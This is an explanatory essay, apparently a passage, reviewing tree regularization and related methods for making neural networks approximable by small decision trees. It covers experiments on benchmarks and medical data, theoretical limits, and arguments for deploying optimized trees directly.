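The researchers first replaced the random weight vectors that supplied extra training examples for the single estimator, because with several estimators these "introduced more noise than signal". The new examples are random mixtures of the target network's recent weights. A mixture might take 50% of one weight vector, 30% of another and 20% of a third. If a weight was 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 in those three, it becomes 1.04 in the mixture. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the recent weights. The program then grows a tree for each region to find the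 true APLs.

Another refinement is to fix the random seed for growing trees. To save time, many programs consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so the same network can have a different APL each time they grow a tree. No estimator can predict that variation from the weights. With a fixed seed, the same weights always lead to the same tree.

The table shows the squared error of the predicted APLs over 500 epochs:

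| Comparison | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random tree growing | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Fixed seed | 0.024 | 0.371 |

If we take square roots, the mixtures reduce the typical error from about a quarter of a test to an eighth, and the fixed seed reduces it from about a third to 0.15. Both improvements are large. Wu and colleagues give no separate error figure for pruning, the remaining refinement.

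Mixtures don't solve the estimator's problem with slopes, however, because they vary only in directions in which the recent weight vectors varied. Fixing the seed makes the APL repeatable, but a different seed might give a different APL for the same network.

The learning rate also has to be low. On a toy problem with 25 regions, Wu and colleagues found that a high rate made the APLs swing back and forth. The estimators in effect memorized the values from the last epoch, and the network ended up with a trivial boundary.

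### A test with five rectangles

To compare the penalties, Wu and colleagues built a problem from five rectangles side by side, each 1 wide and 0.5 high. The first three are centred at a height of 0.4 and the other two at 0.6. Each region was the part of the horizontal axis that one rectangle spanned. The training set had only 250 points, and 5% were mislabelled. The test points were dense and had no label errors.

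| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average APL over the five regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Sparsemax gave higher accuracy and shorter paths than the sum. The single-tree penalty gave the shortest paths but much lower accuracy, and raising its strength soon reduced the network's boundary to one straight line.

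Still, the correct answer is far simpler than any of these networks. Within a region, two tests are enough, one for the bottom edge of the rectangle and one for the top. An APL of 8.2 is more than four times that, partly because the trees could have leaves with a single input and so followed every small bend in the boundary. A single tree for all five regions needs at most three tests: whether x is below 3, then one for each edge. Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that very careful tuning might let the single-tree penalty find the true structure, but they say this is hard to do consistently. Since one small tree would be enough for this problem, the example supports regional regularization as an easier way to train.

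### Four benchmark datasets

The next experiments used real data from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI):

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 45,211 | 17 | Does a customer sign up after a marketing call? |
| Gamma | 19,020 | 11 | Is a simulated telescope image signal or background? |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 | Does a person earn over $50,000 a year? |
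| Wine | 4,898 | 11 | Does a wine score at least 5 out of 10? |

Here, Wu and colleagues used k-means, rather than an expert's judgment, to divide the data into five regions. This standard algorithm places a given number of centres in the data and assigns each example to the nearest one. The team trained six-layer networks at 20 regularization strengths, three times each, and measured performance with the F1 score. F1 combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. If both shares are 20%, F1 is 0.2.

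Regional regularization did best at low APLs on all four datasets. Its advantage over the single-tree penalty was clearest at APLs of 3 to 6 for Bank, 4 to 7 for Gamma, 5 to 8 for Adult and 3 to 4 for Wine. L2 produced few networks with small trees on Gamma, Adult and Wine, and slightly increasing its strength often produced a network that gave every input the same answer. With strong regularization, the regional networks performed about as well as directly trained trees, one for each cluster.

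This is decent evidence that the penalty does what it was designed to do, though the measure of complexity favours it. Wu and colleagues scored every network by its average APL within the five clusters, since the APL of a single tree would overstate the number of decisions needed within one cluster. That is reasonable, but only the networks with regional penalties were trained to keep those APLs low.

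The score also excludes the work of finding the right tree. To place a bank customer in a cluster by hand, a person would have to compare the customer's 17 features with each of five cluster centres, which takes 85 subtractions and 85 squarings. Reading the tree afterwards might take five tests. Hospital units don't require this extra work, because staff already know which unit a patient is in.

The Bank results are weak in absolute terms. The plotted F1 scores range from 0.04 to 0.20, so even the best network misses most of the customers who sign up, or is usually wrong when it predicts that someone will.

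### Penalizing the number of tests instead

On the same four datasets, Wu and colleagues tried a penalty on the total number of nodes in a single extracted tree. It did worse than both the single-tree APL penalty and the regional one. As they increased its strength, the networks went from accurate with long paths to inaccurate with short paths, with few in between.

One reason they give is that the node count penalizes branching that adds no work for the reader. A balanced tree in which every input goes through three tests has seven tests in total. Adding a level raises the APL from 3 to 4 but the number of tests from 7 to 15. A strong penalty on the count therefore tends to leave a trivial tree. The count also varies more than the APL between similar networks, which makes it harder for an estimator to learn.

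For someone who wants to check the entire tree, though, the total count would be the more relevant number.

### Sepsis patients

Doctors suggested the regions for the medical experiments. Wu and colleagues again used the records of 11,786 sepsis patients in intensive care to predict treatments, including mechanical ventilation, sedation, dialysis and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They first grouped the patients by SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, into those more than one standard deviation below the mean, those within one standard deviation of it, and those more than one above it. They also grouped the patients separately by the five care units (medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac, and cardiac surgical).

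The network had five outputs, so a region's complexity was the sum of five APLs. Every new weight vector required 15 trees for the SOFA groups or 25 for the care units.

Here are two of the extracted trees for ventilation, with the number of inputs at each leaf:

```
Low SOFA score
inhaled oxygen fraction <= 0.398?
  yes: no ventilation                      4,523
  no:  blood oxygen saturation <= 97.76%?
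         yes: no ventilation               2,296
         no:  inhaled oxygen fraction <= 0.402?
                yes: ventilation             897
                no:  no ventilation          960

High SOFA score
coma scale <= 12.911?
  yes: ventilation                         8,414
  no:  no ventilation                      3,489
```

The APL is 1.69 for the low-score tree and exactly 1 for the high-score tree, where a single test of consciousness is enough to reproduce the network's answers. The network predicts ventilation for 14% of inputs in the low-score group and 71% in the high-score group. A single tree for both groups would have to combine the two trees' rules.

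The low-score tree predicts ventilation only when the oxygen fraction is between 0.398 and 0.402, almost exactly 40%. That looks more like a common machine setting than a medical threshold, so the network may have partly learned to recognize patients who are already receiving treatment. This is a good argument for having a tree, because a doctor reading it could spot the problem within a minute or so.

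Wu and colleagues report that, for each treatment and both groupings, the regional networks have a much higher AUC than all the others over some range of APLs. The single-tree penalty did poorly. Its networks sometimes stayed close to the unregularized ones and sometimes had both long paths and low accuracy. The paper plots three runs at 20 penalty strengths but gives no table of AUCs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

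### HIV patients

The HIV data cover 53,236 patients. On medical advice, Wu and colleagues grouped them by their initial number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood: under 200, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and over 500. The network predicted 15 outcomes, and the paper shows four: death, onset of AIDS, poor adherence to treatment, and suppression of the virus.

Wu and colleagues again report a range of APLs where the regional networks clearly beat the rest. But the plotted AUCs for the onset of AIDS run only from 0.55 to 0.59, so any advantage there is small, and even the best network is not far above guessing.

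The path lengths are also hard to interpret. For death, the plotted APLs run from about 10 to 22, but one of the trees shown for that outcome sends most inputs through three tests and none through more than four. The plot may add up the APLs of all four groups, or the trees in the figure may use a larger minimum leaf size. The counts in the figure are doubtful too, because two trees for supposedly separate groups of patients contain exactly 71,289 inputs each and share a leaf with identical counts. The sepsis trees seem to be the more reliable illustration.

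### The added running cost

Wu and colleagues found that an epoch on the sepsis data with five estimators took 6.6 seconds, only 0.7 seconds more than with the single-tree penalty. Refreshing all five estimators took 39.9 seconds, less than twice as long as refreshing one.

Regional training would take about 3.4 times as long as training with L2 regularization if the estimators were retrained every 25 epochs, and 19 times as long if they were retrained every epoch. The benchmark experiments retrained them even more often, every 50 gradient steps. With 128 examples per step, one pass through the full bank data takes about 350 steps, enough for seven retrainings per epoch. Wu and colleagues call the method "not computationally expensive", and the training time is manageable for networks of this size, but most of it goes to the frequent retraining that keeps the method stable. When there are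 many regions, they suggest retraining only some of the estimators each time.

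## Other ways to bring networks and trees together

Much of the difficulty in tree regularization comes from the estimator network. Other researchers have looked for easier ways to get a network that a small tree can imitate. Some penalize the weights directly, and others change the tree's tests or build the starting network from a tree.

### A penalty on the weights

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, argue that training two interdependent networks at once takes a lot of time and careful tuning. Their alternative, L1-orthogonal regularization, is an explicit formula in the weights, so gradient descent can use it without an estimator, and the method needs no tree until training is over.

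The formula relies on the geometry of a single unit. With two features, a first-layer unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which equals zero along a line perpendicular to the weight vector (w₁, w₂). If both weights are 1, the line is diagonal. If they are 1 and 0.05, it is nearly vertical, because x₁ shifts by only 0.05 when x₂ changes by 1. If they are 1 and 0, it is exactly vertical, and a tree can copy it with one test on x₁. An L1 penalty that drives all but one of a unit's weights toward zero therefore favours boundaries that a tree can easily approximate.

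With sparsity alone, though, many units might make nearly the same cut, which would limit what the network can predict. Schaaf and colleagues therefore add a term that is lowest when the weight vectors in a layer are perpendicular and have length 1. Two sparse vectors can only be perpendicular if they use different features. The full penalty is

$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^\top W_l - I \rVert_1$$

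Here Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, with one column per unit, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The product WₗᵀWₗ has the squared length of each column on its diagonal and the inner products of different columns elsewhere. If the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the product equals the identity matrix I and the second term is zero.

Take a layer with two inputs and two units, whose weight vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8):

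$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.96 \\ 0.96 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The L1 part is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.8 and the orthogonal part is 1.92. With both strengths set to 1, the penalty is 4.72. Other pairs of vectors have a lower one:

| Weight vectors | Cuts | L1 part | Orthogonal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | slanted, nearly parallel | 2.8 | 1.92 | 4.72 |
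| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | both vertical | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | slanted, perpendicular | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | one vertical, one horizontal | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The penalty does not depend on the biases, which set where each cut lies. Two units that test the same feature at different thresholds therefore receive the same penalty as two identical units, although trees often need such pairs. For instance, the left and right edges of the box that approximates the parabola are both tests on x.

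Sparse weights also don't guarantee an axis-aligned boundary in a network with several layers. Suppose one unit outputs max(0, x₁) and another outputs max(0, x₂). Each depends on a single feature, but if the next layer adds their outputs and compares the sum with 1, the boundary is diagonal.

### How L1-orthogonal regularization performed

Schaaf and colleagues tested the penalty on the parabola task and seven public datasets of 150 to 100,000 examples and 4 to 50 features. The tasks included identifying Iris species, diagnosing breast tumours, predicting which Titanic passengers survived and separating poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. They compared L1-orthogonal regularization with L1 regularization alone, orthogonal regularization alone, tree regularization, unregularized networks and directly trained trees.

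On the parabola, only tree regularization combined a high AUC with a short APL. L1-orthogonal regularization produced small trees, but the networks were relatively inaccurate. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the penalty has little variety to exploit when there are only two features. The arithmetic supports this explanation. The first layer has 100 units, but a plane has only two perpendicular directions, so the orthogonal part of the penalty is lowest when 98 of the weight vectors shrink to zero. The two remaining units can make only two cuts, but the box needs three.

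The new penalty did better on real data. It roughly matched tree regularization on Iris, and Schaaf and colleagues report that it gave the best combinations of AUC and APL on the remaining datasets. Its lead over plain L1 and directly trained trees was small on the Iris and breast cancer data and larger on the Titanic, mushroom and Pima diabetes data. The orthogonal part alone didn't shrink the trees much on any real dataset. Schaaf and colleagues plot these comparisons but don't tabulate the AUCs, so the lead is hard to quantify.

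Schaaf and colleagues report tree regularization results for only three datasets. On the others, they could not get the APL to fall as they raised the penalty. They used the 25-unit estimator from the parabola task throughout, and Wu and colleagues did train tree-regularized networks on one of the missing datasets, the Adult income data. The failure is good evidence that the method is hard to get working, but weak evidence about how the two penalties compare when both work.

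To measure fidelity, Schaaf and colleagues took the smallest extracted tree whose network predicted as well as an unregularized one, then repeated the training on five random splits of the data:

| Dataset | L1-orthogonal | L1 | Tree regularization | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Iris | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Pima diabetes | 90% | 87% | – | 86% |
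| Titanic | 94% | 93% | – | 89% |
| Mushroom | 98% | 98% | – | 98% |
| Adult | 95% | 95% | – | 94% |
| Hospital readmission | 92% | – | – | 81% |

The improvement over no penalty is large for hospital readmission and modest elsewhere. The extra term improves on plain L1 by at most three percentage points, about as much as the results varied between splits. Its main benefit seems to be shorter paths.

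Schaaf and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random weights and counted how often all ten extracted trees gave the same answer. On the Titanic data, the trees agreed on every test passenger at an APL of 4.7. Under a stronger penalty, at an APL of 2.4, they agreed on only 70% of passengers, even though each tree matched its own network on 98% on average. Stronger penalties usually raised fidelity but made the trees agree less often, although the hospital data did not follow this pattern.

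Very high fidelity can also mean that the network has become too simple. One tree for the mushroom data tested only whether a mushroom was odourless, and the network it approximated had an AUC of 0.88. Schaaf and colleagues thought this tree revealed too little about the network and preferred one with an APL of 6.1.

The clearest advantage is speed:

| Training time in seconds | L1-orthogonal | Tree regularization |
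|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 42.7 | 2,841.6 |
| Iris | 0.59 | 17.8 |
| Breast cancer | 6.4 | 471.5 |

Tree regularization took 30 to 73 times as long, a far larger ratio than on Wu and colleagues' speech data. These datasets are small, which probably explains much of the difference. One pass through the parabola data takes about 0.04 seconds, and any work on an estimator takes far longer.

### Trees with nonlinear tests

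Richer tests can also help a tree approximate a network more closely. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* uses such tests to predict whether an electricity grid stays stable after a fault. The researchers first fitted an ordinary tree to a recurrent network. The network was 97.3% accurate and the tree 75.0%, and their predictions matched in only 76.1% of cases. The researchers attributed this to the tree's axis-aligned tests, which are poorly suited to a strongly nonlinear physical system.

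They wrote down the power-flow equations of a miniature grid with two generators and took eight nonlinear terms from them, such as the sine of a generator's power angle and the load multiplied by the square of the voltage. The tree can test these terms as well as the raw measurements. Each test still compares one number with one threshold, but a threshold on load times voltage squared is a curve on a plot of voltage against load. The tree also predicts the network's probability rather than its rounded answer, so a case with a 59% predicted probability of being stable can get a different explanation from one at 96%.

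A large gap remained, so the researchers added the path-length penalty as well. The last column shows ordinary tree regularization at the same strengths:

| Penalty strength | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity, ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
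| 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Most of the improvement in fidelity comes from the penalty. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the nonlinear terms add 1.6 percentage points of fidelity, or 8 of the 500 test cases, and better training of the estimator adds about two points. Raising the strength from 0.01 to 1 adds 12.4 points but lowers the network's accuracy by 2.8 points. At a strength of 100, the tree matches the network almost perfectly, but the network is less accurate than a coin toss.

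The resulting rules are fairly long. The researchers counted about 13 nonlinear terms per rule on average at the end of training, so a typical path has at least 13 tests. A grid engineer may recognize each quantity but would need a while to work through such a path by hand.

The path-length penalty improves fidelity only indirectly, by making the network simpler. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019) proposes a more direct method. It trains an unrestricted predictor together with a simple "witness" of a type the user chooses in advance, such as a decision tree, and uses the discrepancy between their outputs to adjust both.

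### Starting the network from a tree

A tree can also be turned into a network. Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*, trace exact translations back to 1990. In these translations, the first hidden layer has a unit for each of the tree's cuts, the second has a unit for each leaf, and the output layer stores the leaves' answers. Training the network requires replacing the on-off units with smooth ones. Very steep units reproduce the tree almost exactly but are flat nearly everywhere, so their gradients provide little information for training.

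The goal of most of this work is better starting weights rather than explanations. In *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees*, Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2017) use the tree only as a guide to the number of units and their connections. They say that their mapping "is not intended to reproduce the decision tree".

A recent version keeps more of the tree. Wang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *TreePIN²*, turn each test into a pair of sigmoid units, one close to 1 when the input passes the test and the other close to 1 when it fails. Further units combine the tests along a path. If the path so far has activity h and the next test has response q, the new activity is

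$$h' = \max(0,\; h + q - 1)$$

Two responses of 0.9 give an activity of 0.8, and a third such response lowers it to 0.7. The output layer adds up the activities of all paths that lead to the same class. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight and bias.

After 50 epochs, the networks beat their source trees on eleven of twelve tasks, so they can't still be computing the same function. Wang and colleagues report how often tree and network agreed before training but not afterwards. The accuracies do put limits on the later figure, however. If a network is right on 97.2% of inputs and a tree on 65.7%, the network must be right and the tree wrong on at least 31.5%, so they agree on 68.5% at most. The table applies this reasoning to the six classification tasks:

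| Task | Tree accuracy | Trained network accuracy | Agreement before training | Possible agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 85.1% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 75.2–95.0% |
| Banknotes | 96.5% | 99.96% | 62.2% | 96.4–96.5% |
| Breast cancer | 92.9% | 96.9% | 54.0% | 89.8–96.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 65.7% | 97.2% | 72.6% | 62.9–68.5% |
| Spam | 90.2% | 93.7% | 78.0% | 83.9–96.5% |
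| Wine | 89.9% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 86.5–93.2% |

Agreement between the network and its source tree starts low because soft responses lose activity along a path. It must then have risen during training on four of the tasks, but this doesn't show that the network still follows the tree, since any two accurate models agree on most inputs. On the digits, agreement fell, and the tree is wrong about the network's answer for nearly a third of the images or more. The network's internal steps can also change, since a unit that began as a test of one feature can come to use all the others as well. The source tree is therefore no longer a reliable description of the trained network, and getting one requires extracting a new tree.

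*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a tool for editing a model's rules. The user writes or edits a tree, and CoExplain converts it into a network, trains the network and extracts a new tree to show the user. In the cautious mode, training changes only the thresholds. In the freer mode, it can change every weight, and a penalty is meant to keep the new tree similar to the user's, as measured by the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other.

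This edit distance has no gradient either, so a second network estimates it from the weights. CoExplain is in effect tree regularization that favors similarity to a given tree instead of short paths, much as Ross suggested. However, the printed penalty is the squared difference between the estimated and true distances. Minimizing this would make the estimate accurate without bringing the trees closer together, so Chen and colleagues presumably penalize the estimated distance itself.

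Lutz and colleagues found that first layers that start out sparse stay sparse through training. That would keep many of the network's cuts close to axis-aligned without any penalty. But their networks start from collections of trees, so this doesn't imply that one small tree could describe the trained network.

### What theory says about the fit

The trade-off between steep units and trainable ones has a counterpart in theory. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and measures a function's complexity by its Radon total variation. This is roughly the smallest total size of the weights that such a network needs to produce the function, given unlimited units.

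With a single feature, the measure essentially adds up all changes in slope. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10. The slope goes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, so the measure is 20. Over a width of 0.01, it is 200. A decision tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 with no ramp, which makes the measure infinite, and Kumar proves that this holds for any number of features. A shallow network with a fixed limit on this measure therefore can't approximate a tree's output arbitrarily closely. It would need more layers or ever larger weights.

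Smoothing the tree by replacing its hard tests with ramps or sigmoids generally leaves the cost infinite if the tree tests two or more different features. Blurring the whole function with a bell curve makes the cost finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features. For a blur of width 0.1 and a region of fixed volume, each extra feature multiplies the bound by about 38.

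This matters for penalties that shrink the weights to get simple boundaries. In the experiments, Kumar estimates the cost as half the sum of the squared weights, which is the L2 penalty up to a constant. For a shallow network, L2 therefore directly discourages the sharp steps in a tree's output. This is consistent with the rounded boundary that L2 produced on the parabola task, although that network had three hidden layers. A small tree can represent some functions that a network needs very large weights to represent, so small weights don't reliably indicate that a small tree can approximate the network.

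The theorem does not rule out a network whose yes-or-no answers match a tree exactly. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside a box and falls off outside it. If only a score of 1 counts as "yes", the network reproduces the box exactly, at finite cost. The cut-off sits at the very top of the score, so a slight error would move the boundary. Making the score drop faster outside the box brings it closer to the tree's output but raises the bound on the cost. Doubling the steepness multiplies the bound's leading term by 4 with two features and by 1,024 with ten.

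Tree regularization rounds the network's probabilities before it grows the tree, so the tree only has to match the network's answers. The power-grid method is more demanding because its tree has to reproduce the probabilities themselves. Kumar's theorem also doesn't cover networks with several hidden layers or predict what training will find. Its most important limitation is that it concerns how well a network can approximate a tree, while fidelity depends on how large a tree has to be to imitate a given network.

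*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that an algorithm can recover a decision tree from a network in polynomial time if the network implicitly computes the tree and its internal activity represents the tree's partial paths in a suitable way. Polynomial time means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The algorithm is faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or from a network's outputs alone because it also uses the network's internal activity. Tree regularization fits its trees with CART, which uses only the outputs. The path-length penalty also doesn't reward a tree-like internal structure, so a tree-regularized network may give the same outputs as a small tree without meeting the algorithm's conditions.

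## The case for deploying a decision tree instead

Tree regularization leaves the user with a network that makes the predictions and a tree that approximates them. The strongest objection to this arrangement is that if the tree matches the network well enough to trust, the user can deploy the tree alone, and otherwise the tree fails to explain what the network does.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general version of this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that an explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong some of the time. If it matches the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell in advance which cases those are.

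For yes-or-no predictions, simple arithmetic sharpens the point. Suppose a network and its tree disagree on 100 of 1,000 patients. Exactly one of them is right about each of those patients, say the network for 65 and the tree for 35. The network is then more accurate by 30 patients, or three percentage points, and this entire lead comes from patients for whom the tree gives the wrong account of the network. (The network may still rank patients more finely, because a leaf treats everyone in it alike.)

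High agreement isn't enough for Rudin either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so an explanation of a model that predicts arrests from only age and criminal history could wrongly refer to race. An extracted tree could mislead in the same way, because CART fits it using only the network's inputs and outputs.

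Rudin also called it a myth that an accurate model must be complicated. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one error.

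Rudin suggested a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, a hospital with a tree-regularized network would have to show that the network performs better than the best available decision tree.

In the LessWrong discussion of tree regularization, a commenter drew a more favorable conclusion from the same dilemma. If the extracted tree is about as accurate as the network, people could deploy the tree and use the network only to find it, since gradient descent works well on networks. The tree's fidelity to the network would then hardly matter, because nobody would use the network. The extracted tree would instead need to be better than the trees people can find in other ways.

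### Searching for the best small tree

CART chooses one test at a time, so it can miss a tree that is both smaller and more accurate. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{number of mistakes}}{N} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where N is the number of training examples and λ is now the price of a leaf. At a price of 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct mistakes on at least 1% of the examples to be worth adding.

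Trying every tree would take far too long. The fastest exact methods use branch and bound, which rules out whole families of trees without growing them. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) explains the bounds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples reach a node and 95 of them have the same label. Making the node a leaf adds a penalty of 0.015, with 0.01 for the leaf and 0.005 for the five mistakes. Any subtree in its place would have at least two leaves and a penalty of at least 0.02, so the search can stop there.

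Earlier studies found that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, confirmed that optimal trees are on average smaller and more accurate. They also found that more data did not close the gap and that careful tuning of the search settings is essential.

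Exact search struggles with deep trees and with hundreds of features. Babbar and colleagues therefore search thoroughly only near the top of the tree and assume greedy choices below, which they then replace with optimal subtrees. This works because greedy choices near the leaves reduce accuracy only slightly. On a bike rental dataset, their method took about 10 seconds where the exact search took about 1,000, with a similar result. The method can also solve the two-switch problem, in which CART has no basis for choosing its first cut. It tries each switch at the top and completes the tree greedily with the other, which then separates the answers perfectly.

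These algorithms need yes-or-no features, so a program first has to choose possible thresholds for measurements such as blood pressure. The resulting tree is the best only among trees that use those thresholds.

In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) instead make each test more flexible. Each node applies a learned curve to one feature, so a single node could pick out the narrow oxygen range that took two tests in the sepsis tree. They report smaller trees with better performance, but a person has to read a curve at each node.

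Rudin questioned whether it is fair to compare CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. This matters for judging tree regularization, because a network that beats a CART tree may have a much smaller lead over an optimized tree.

### Trees that come from networks

*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) builds directly on the commenter's idea of using a network to produce a tree. It trains a network that reads a table of labelled examples and outputs a finished decision tree up to five tests deep. The user can then discard both the network and the table.

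The network learned from many artificial datasets. For each, it produced a tree, and training adjusted the network's weights to improve the tree's predictions. The yes-or-no tests have no useful gradient here either, but Wang and Johansson did not need an estimator network. Their program applies the hard tests when it computes a prediction and treats them as smooth when it computes the gradient.

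Wang and Johansson tested the trees on 64 real tasks. With 100 training examples, the average AUC was higher than that of GradTree, which fits the same kind of tree by gradient descent from scratch, by 0.069 on one collection of tasks and 0.077 on another. Training the generated tree further on the task's own data improved it again. They describe the method only as competitive with CART, optimal trees and trees trained on the outputs of a large pretrained network, and they tested it with at most 1,000 training examples. Networks can evidently produce good small trees, but not clearly better ones than a direct search finds.

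### Trees that a computer can verify

Another reason to deploy a tree is that a computer can prove things about its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER for this purpose. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. VIPER turns a trained network into a tree by repeating four steps:

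1. Play several games, with the network in control the first time and the latest tree after that.
2. Record which action the network would take in each situation that comes up.
3. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing a situation more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Grow a new tree with CART.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach, and it needs to learn how to act in them. The weighting in step 3 keeps the tree small. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

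Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. The tree played perfectly in 50 trial games. But a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree to handle this case, ran the program again, and proved in under five seconds that the revised tree never loses.

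The original network did not have this flaw, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others. A proof about the tree doesn't carry over to a network that sometimes acts differently, so the user has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof.

A decision tree that a computer can run easily may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't simulate the deep trees that VIPER grows. These trees are also larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% below the network.

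A recent successor, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), verifies decision trees but leaves the neural networks in control. Farooq and Iqbal extracted the trees from networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones. Each tree had about 1,800 tests and matched 97.9% of the network's moves. Using the trees, a verification program calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, under the limit of 1%. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks, and the resulting safety figures differed from the program's by less than 0.6 percentage points.

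That is reassuring, but with a fidelity of 97.9%, the tree would still choose a different move from the network about four times per drone in a flight of 200 steps. The evidence about the networks comes from the simulations and isn't a proof.

### When one tree is enough

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a small model can be expected to match a black box when outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can predict the difference. Complicated models tend to fit this noise and do worse on new data, so the user has to move to simpler ones. Noise also makes many different models look about equally good, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If simple models can approximate complicated ones reasonably well, a large set of good models probably includes a simple one.

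Images and language are different, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate there.

Wu and colleagues made a similar assumption when they hoped that some of a network's many optima would be simple. Rudin, though, advises looking for the simple model directly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to find nearly all the sparse trees that are almost as good as the best one. The question then becomes, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) put it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, "which accurate model should we choose?" A doctor could, for example, reject a tree that relies on a suspicious oxygen threshold and choose another of similar accuracy.

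A single tree can predict much less accurately than an ensemble even when the outcome is noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes predicting household income from a survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. A single small tree accounted for 28% of the variation in income among new respondents, while an ensemble of 500 trees accounted for 55%. Even the ensemble left almost half the variation unexplained, so the outcome is probably noisy. An optimized tree might narrow the gap, but to match the ensemble it would have to account for about twice as much variation as the small tree did.

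*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, between single sparse trees and XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many trees. The single tree's accuracy was within two percentage points of XGBoost's on 11 of the 17 datasets in the main table, and the largest gap was 6.6 points. Even a two-point gap can matter. On a dataset of phishing websites, the single tree was 95.3% accurate and XGBoost was 97.3% accurate, so the single tree made about three-quarters more mistakes.

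Rudin is one of the paper's authors, so this is not a case of opponents looking for exceptions to her view.

### Passing on the hard cases

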